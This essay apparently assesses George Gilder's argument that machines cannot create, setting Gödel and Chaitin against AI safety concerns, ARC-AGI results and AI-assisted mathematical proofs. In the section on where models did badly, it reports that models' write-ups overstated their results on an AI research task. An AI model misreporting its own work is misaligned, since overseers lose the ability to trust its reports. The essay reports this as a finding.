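In *Life after Google*, Gilder says that "Gödel dictates a mathematics of creativity" and attributes this mathematics to Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory. Gilder takes it to show that technology can advance only by transcending the deterministic logic of existing computers, but he doesn't explain why. Even the sympathetic reviewer of *Gaming AI* for the Independent Institute complains that the book mentions Chaitin's mathematics with "no further information or explanation".

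In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin (2015) measures a mathematical theory by the length of the program that generates its theorems. Most long strings of bits are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can produce it. But a theory of N bits can't prove that any particular string much longer than N bits is incompressible. To prove more, mathematicians need new axioms that contain new information. Chaitin concludes that mathematics is creative. This result is probably the closest that any of Gilder's sources comes to supporting him, because it shows that a fixed set of axioms can't prove every mathematical truth.

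It doesn't show that the new information has to come from a mind, and Chaitin looks for its source in random mutation. His book *Proving Darwin* (2012) describes a model in which organisms are computer programs and an organism's fitness is the number it calculates. A random mutation, itself a program, rewrites the organism, and the new version survives only if it calculates a bigger number. Chaitin compared how long three methods would take to reach the largest number that any program of N bits can produce. Choosing the best possible mutation at every step, which he called intelligent design, would take about N steps. Blind search would take about 2ᴺ, and random mutation with selection between N² and N³. For N = 100, that is about 100 steps for intelligent design, about 10³⁰ for blind search, and between ten thousand and a million for evolution. In the 2015 article, Chaitin describes the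 project as "programming without a programmer".

A mutated program may run forever, and no ordinary computer can always recognise when this will happen, so Chaitin's model uses one of Turing's oracles to discard such programs. The full model therefore can't run on a real computer, which could give Gilder's case some support. But the oracle only rejects programs, without proposing any, and it has no purpose of its own, so it is a poor stand-in for an entrepreneur.

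In his review of *Life after Google*, Gerard mistakenly describes *Proving Darwin* as a "book of intelligent design advocacy". Chaitin was trying to prove that Darwin's mechanism works, and his model includes intelligent design only as a standard of comparison. The mistake is understandable, because Chaitin rejects materialism, though not evolution. He says he hopes idealism, the view that mind or information is more basic than matter, will replace materialism, and he warmly endorsed *Non-Computable You* (Marks, 2022), a book from the Discovery Institute's press.

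Gerard's main point is stronger: Gödel, Turing and Shannon never proved that creativity needs a human consciousness. He quotes the logician Torkel Franzén, who objected that human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules, so the incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to it. Gilder might welcome that, since he wants human thought to be exempt, but much of what computers produce is exempt in the same way. A program that forecasts the weather follows exact rules, but its forecasts aren't theorems and don't have to be consistent with one another. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent, but that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

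### Consciousness and the verdict on Asilomar

Gilder's confidence seems to rest less on these theorems than on a premise about the mind. "Thinking doesn't produce consciousness. Consciousness produces thinking," he told the Hoover Institution. *Gaming AI* supports the premise with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign means something only to an interpreter. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* (2020) explains that the number 12 is separate from the eggs in the carton, and somebody has to connect the two. Gilder applies this to Go, the board game in which a Google DeepMind program beat the best human players. Without an interpreter, he says, there are only black and white stones on a board, with no strategy and no winner.

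This is a serious philosophical position, close to the one John Searle defended in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. But Searle allowed that the man's answers might be as good as a native speaker's, and the Go program won whether or not it understood anything. Superintelligence is a matter of ability, so an argument that machines lack understanding doesn't show that they will lack superhuman ability.

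*Life after Google* simply asserts that "a machine by definition lacks consciousness". One reader of the review on Econlib replied that he could see half a dozen "bio-machines" nearby, all of whom would claim to be conscious. The reader assumed that people are machines, which Gilder denies, but Gilder can't settle the matter with a definition either. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks that all the standard arguments for or against conscious AI do little to settle the question.

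Gilder argues that because thinking needs consciousness and machines have none, they will always need a person to direct them, so AI is a tool. He told the Hoover Institution that a machine surpasses the human mind only in the sense that an abacus does. In *Freedom and the Future*, Gilder (2026) still maintains that AI depends on human intellect "to explore the world".

This is why Gilder scorned a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, where researchers and executives discussed the future of AI. He wrote that they had come to warn the world of a "dire threat" that they themselves posed. He explained their error by saying, "They forgot Gödel," and added that Elon Musk had essentially funded the event. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), an account published by the organisers, lists Musk as one of five sponsors and gives a broader programme than Gilder's description suggests. The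 participants spent one afternoon on superintelligence, under the title "Science or fiction?", and other sessions covered jobs, law, ethics and the obstacles to human-level AI. The conference's 23 principles, available on LegiScan, include a call for research on how to keep AI systems from "malfunctioning or getting hacked", which people can worry about without believing that a machine will ever have an original thought.

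### Whether an uncreative machine would be safe

The best case for Gilder's conclusion starts from a prediction he quotes in *Gaming AI*. In 1965 I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The computer engineer Robert J. Marks, interviewing Gilder for the podcast reported in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* (2020), objected that software would have to keep creating better software, which takes creativity that computers lack. If he is right, Good's process never starts. Gilder added that AI does "jobs that human beings define". On this view, a machine with no desires won't decide to take over, and if it does harm, some person has given it the wrong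 job.

Gilder defines "create" so strictly that even the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov doesn't qualify. A program equally good at finding weaknesses in a bank's software would endanger the bank, whether or not its discoveries counted as new information. The same applies to Good's prediction. If a machine can find a winning move without creating anything in Gilder's sense, perhaps it can find a better design for a computer without creating anything either. Marks needs a limit on what machines can do, and Gilder's definition doesn't supply one.

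Harm doesn't require desires, either. A virus causes harm without them, and so can an automated system that pursues a badly chosen target very effectively, perhaps too fast for anyone to intervene. Gilder has recognized this kind of danger in finance. In an earlier episode of the same podcast, he argued that running the stock market on ever bigger computers leads to sudden panics. A speaker on Edge, a website for scientists and thinkers, makes a similar point about corporations, which are probably not conscious but can develop goals at odds with those of their owners, employees and customers, though the comparison is imperfect because corporations are full of conscious people.

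Gilder's allies at Mind Matters accept that AI, like fire or electricity, "can be used for evil". They could fairly add that societies deal with dangerous tools through engineering and law, and that calling a tool a menace to mankind may be an exaggeration. But how dangerous a tool is depends on what it can do and who controls it. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous even though they can't have ideas.

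The mathematics that Gilder accuses the Asilomar researchers of forgetting is a reason for caution. Turing showed that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what a program will do, including whether it will always behave as its makers intended. Engineers can still verify particular programs, especially ones designed to be easy to check.

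## What AI systems have produced, set against Gilder's claim

Gilder has continued to apply his theory to new AI systems. In 2023, he told Vish Gain of the technology site Silicon Republic that ChatGPT, released the year before, was "not fundamentally creative" and called it "a consensus engine". He said its answers were "programmed from the past" because such programs find patterns in what people have put on the internet and project them into the future. The Discovery Institute's Mind Matters repeated the remarks with approval. In May 2025, Gilder discussed AI for an hour on Humanize, one of the institute's podcasts.

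In his 2026 review of *How Progress Ends*, by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, Gilder wrote that new skills and technologies need creativity, "measured by surprising anomalies rather than by voluminous averages". As evidence that language models lacked creativity, he cited their scores on a test by the AI researcher François Chollet. The models had grown ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024, but their performance "remained close to zero", and GPT-4 scored about 5 percent.

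### Chollet's test

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar, since a system can pass many tests by having studied similar questions.

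ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of such puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

The recent scores below come from ARC Prize's official list, *Results*. The earlier ones come from Gilder's review, Zeng and colleagues, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition.

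| Version | Earlier score | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 5% (GPT-4) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 100.00% |

Gilder's figures were out of date when he published them. The Decoder, an AI news site, had reported in late 2025 that the original test was effectively solved, though it was not impressed and thought newer methods were "simply overpowering it". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5 percent on the same test in June 2026.

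ARC-AGI-3 partly answers that suspicion, because its scoring penalises players who need many attempts. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its analysis *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Astra also made up its own algebraic shorthand to keep track of the games.

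These results depend on software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3 percent in that set-up, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent.

Probably none of this measures creativity. Somebody devised the rules and goals of every game, and the player only has to discover them. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, and it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. So neither the high scores nor the low ones show whether machines can create. Mathematics offers better candidates for a "surprising anomaly".

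### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. But nearly every point also has twelve others at distance 5, such as the one 3 steps across and 4 up (3² + 4² = 5²). Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, and those become unit distances, about 6n pairs. Erdős chose distances that occur in still more ways and reached

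n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it from doing so.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with an infinite sequence of more elaborate number systems, called number fields.

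OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions for testing the model, which they had not built specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a simplified version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, writes that no human intervened between the setting of the problem and its solution, though people later worked with another AI tool to improve the exposition.

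The answer surprised the experts because nearly all of them believed Erdős. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. The result counts against describing language models as consensus engines, since the model contradicted a consensus that was wrong. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says people missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, doubt Erdős, believe that other number systems were worth exploring and know the relevant parts of number theory. He credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

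Gowers also tries to measure how hard the proof was to find, using the same mathematics as Gilder. He imagines giving experts the shortest string of bits with enough hints for them to reconstruct the proof. An expert could do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers suggests a difficulty of roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. One possible hint, "look for a counterexample", takes one bit as a choice between proving and disproving, but Gowers says it should count for more because experts thought a counterexample so unlikely. If they had given it a 5 percent chance, for instance, its surprisal would be −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits.

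Gowers stresses that this is only a sketch, but it is a more promising way to measure a discovery than anything in Gilder. Gowers asks how much a proof adds to what experts can already find, which is closer to what people mean by originality than ordinary algorithmic information is.

His verdict gives Gilder a little support. He thinks the hints for this proof would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature, and those for the best human work on a related problem would be quite a bit longer. But he expects any remaining human advantage to lie in efficiency rather than in doing things machines cannot do at all, and he doubts it will last. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "without any hesitation".

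### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, concerns formulas that can be run backwards. With one variable, a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope is a straight line such as 3x + 2, and (x − 2)/3 undoes it. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that when this determinant is never zero, one can undo the map near any point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, a single polynomial formula undoes the whole map.

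In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. It is 216 characters long, according to a press report on Human Progress. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. Tao remarks that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The counterexample fits Gilder's economics rather well, because nobody expected it and it passed a test it could easily have failed.

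In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

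Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to solve since he was a student, and steered the work towards an analogy with a simpler setting. Claude did much of the rest, partly in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. Many of its steps astonished him, including a proposal to study the primes up to a number X by chaining together about √X theta lifts, a kind of mathematical construction. For the primes up to a million, that means about a thousand lifts.

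The original proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean accepted every file, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, again with Claude, and six checkers accepted the shorter version.

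Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a readable account of why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Because Alpöge steered the work, the proof is also weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a machine can do alone.

Gilder can't easily dismiss mathematics as mechanical, because his argument from Gödel depends on its being creative. A defender could still say that machines ought to be good at mathematics. In the review of Frey, Gilder grants AI "prowess in linguistic regularities, determinist logic, and mathematical algorithms", and says this blinds it to the complexity of the actual world.

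### Where models have done badly

Other results fit Gilder's view better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI. People had recently devised a method that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen, and the models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find one as good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and because they already knew of the human method, it is unclear how much they invented.

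In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge also used Claude Fable 5 for the Jacobian counterexample, so the model's 2 percent can't reflect a general inability to find anything new. One likely reason for the contrast is that a model can check a counterexample almost at once and discard thousands of failures, whereas each trial of a training method takes time and money, and the outcome may be hard to interpret. Testing most businesses is more like testing a training method, which gives Gilder some reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to enterprise.

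The best evidence for the "consensus engine" comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The models' random sampling of words seems to have varied the wording much more than the idea. People would mention rivers too, but a writer who asks a model for a fresh image will probably get one that many others have already received, even from other companies' models.

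That doesn't make the unit distance proof less original. A model asked for a metaphor can stop at the first acceptable answer, and the usual answer is acceptable. In an unsolved problem the usual answers have already failed, so a model that keeps going has to try something else.

### Who sets the problem

Gilder's defenders can point out that people chose all four of these problems and wrote most of what the models learned from. OpenAI agrees that "people choose the problems that matter". Many of the ideas in the unit distance proof came from human papers, and Scientific American notes that AI tends to copy people's results and present them as its own.

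Human mathematicians depend on others in the same way. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem and learned his methods from other people's work, yet he gets credit for the proof. The training data also can't have contained a counterexample that nobody had found.

A person's part in setting the problem can also be very small. Before Alpöge's proof, a research version of Claude found a more limited result about the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, which began by trying 650 ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people give it.

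But Sumner chose the goal. Gilder admires entrepreneurs most for seeing something worth making before anyone has asked for it, and none of these results shows a machine doing that. This is probably his best remaining defence, but it is much narrower than the claim that machines cannot create, because a machine could still do everything after a person chooses the goal.

### The forecast about Google

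In *Life after Google* (2018), Gilder drew on this theory to predict that "the Google system of the world" would "be swept away in our time". In a review on Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling lists four grounds for the forecast. Gilder thought that statistical analysis could only repeat past patterns and would never produce surprise. He also thought that Google's computing was too centralised, that its data were too insecure, and that giving products away cut it off from the information in prices.

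Gilder's forecast set no deadline beyond "in our time", but eight years later Google is one of the leading developers of AI. Its Gemini 4 Carbon model scored 99.09 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Google's survival doesn't refute the theory of creativity, since the forecast had three other grounds and a company can prosper without creative machines. The evidence counts most against the first ground, because the models that produced the year's surprising mathematical results also began by learning statistical patterns in human writing.

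Gilder expected a new system based on blockchains to replace Google's. Kling pointed out at the time that if human intelligence has elements that computers cannot emulate, "blockchain does nothing to bridge that gap."
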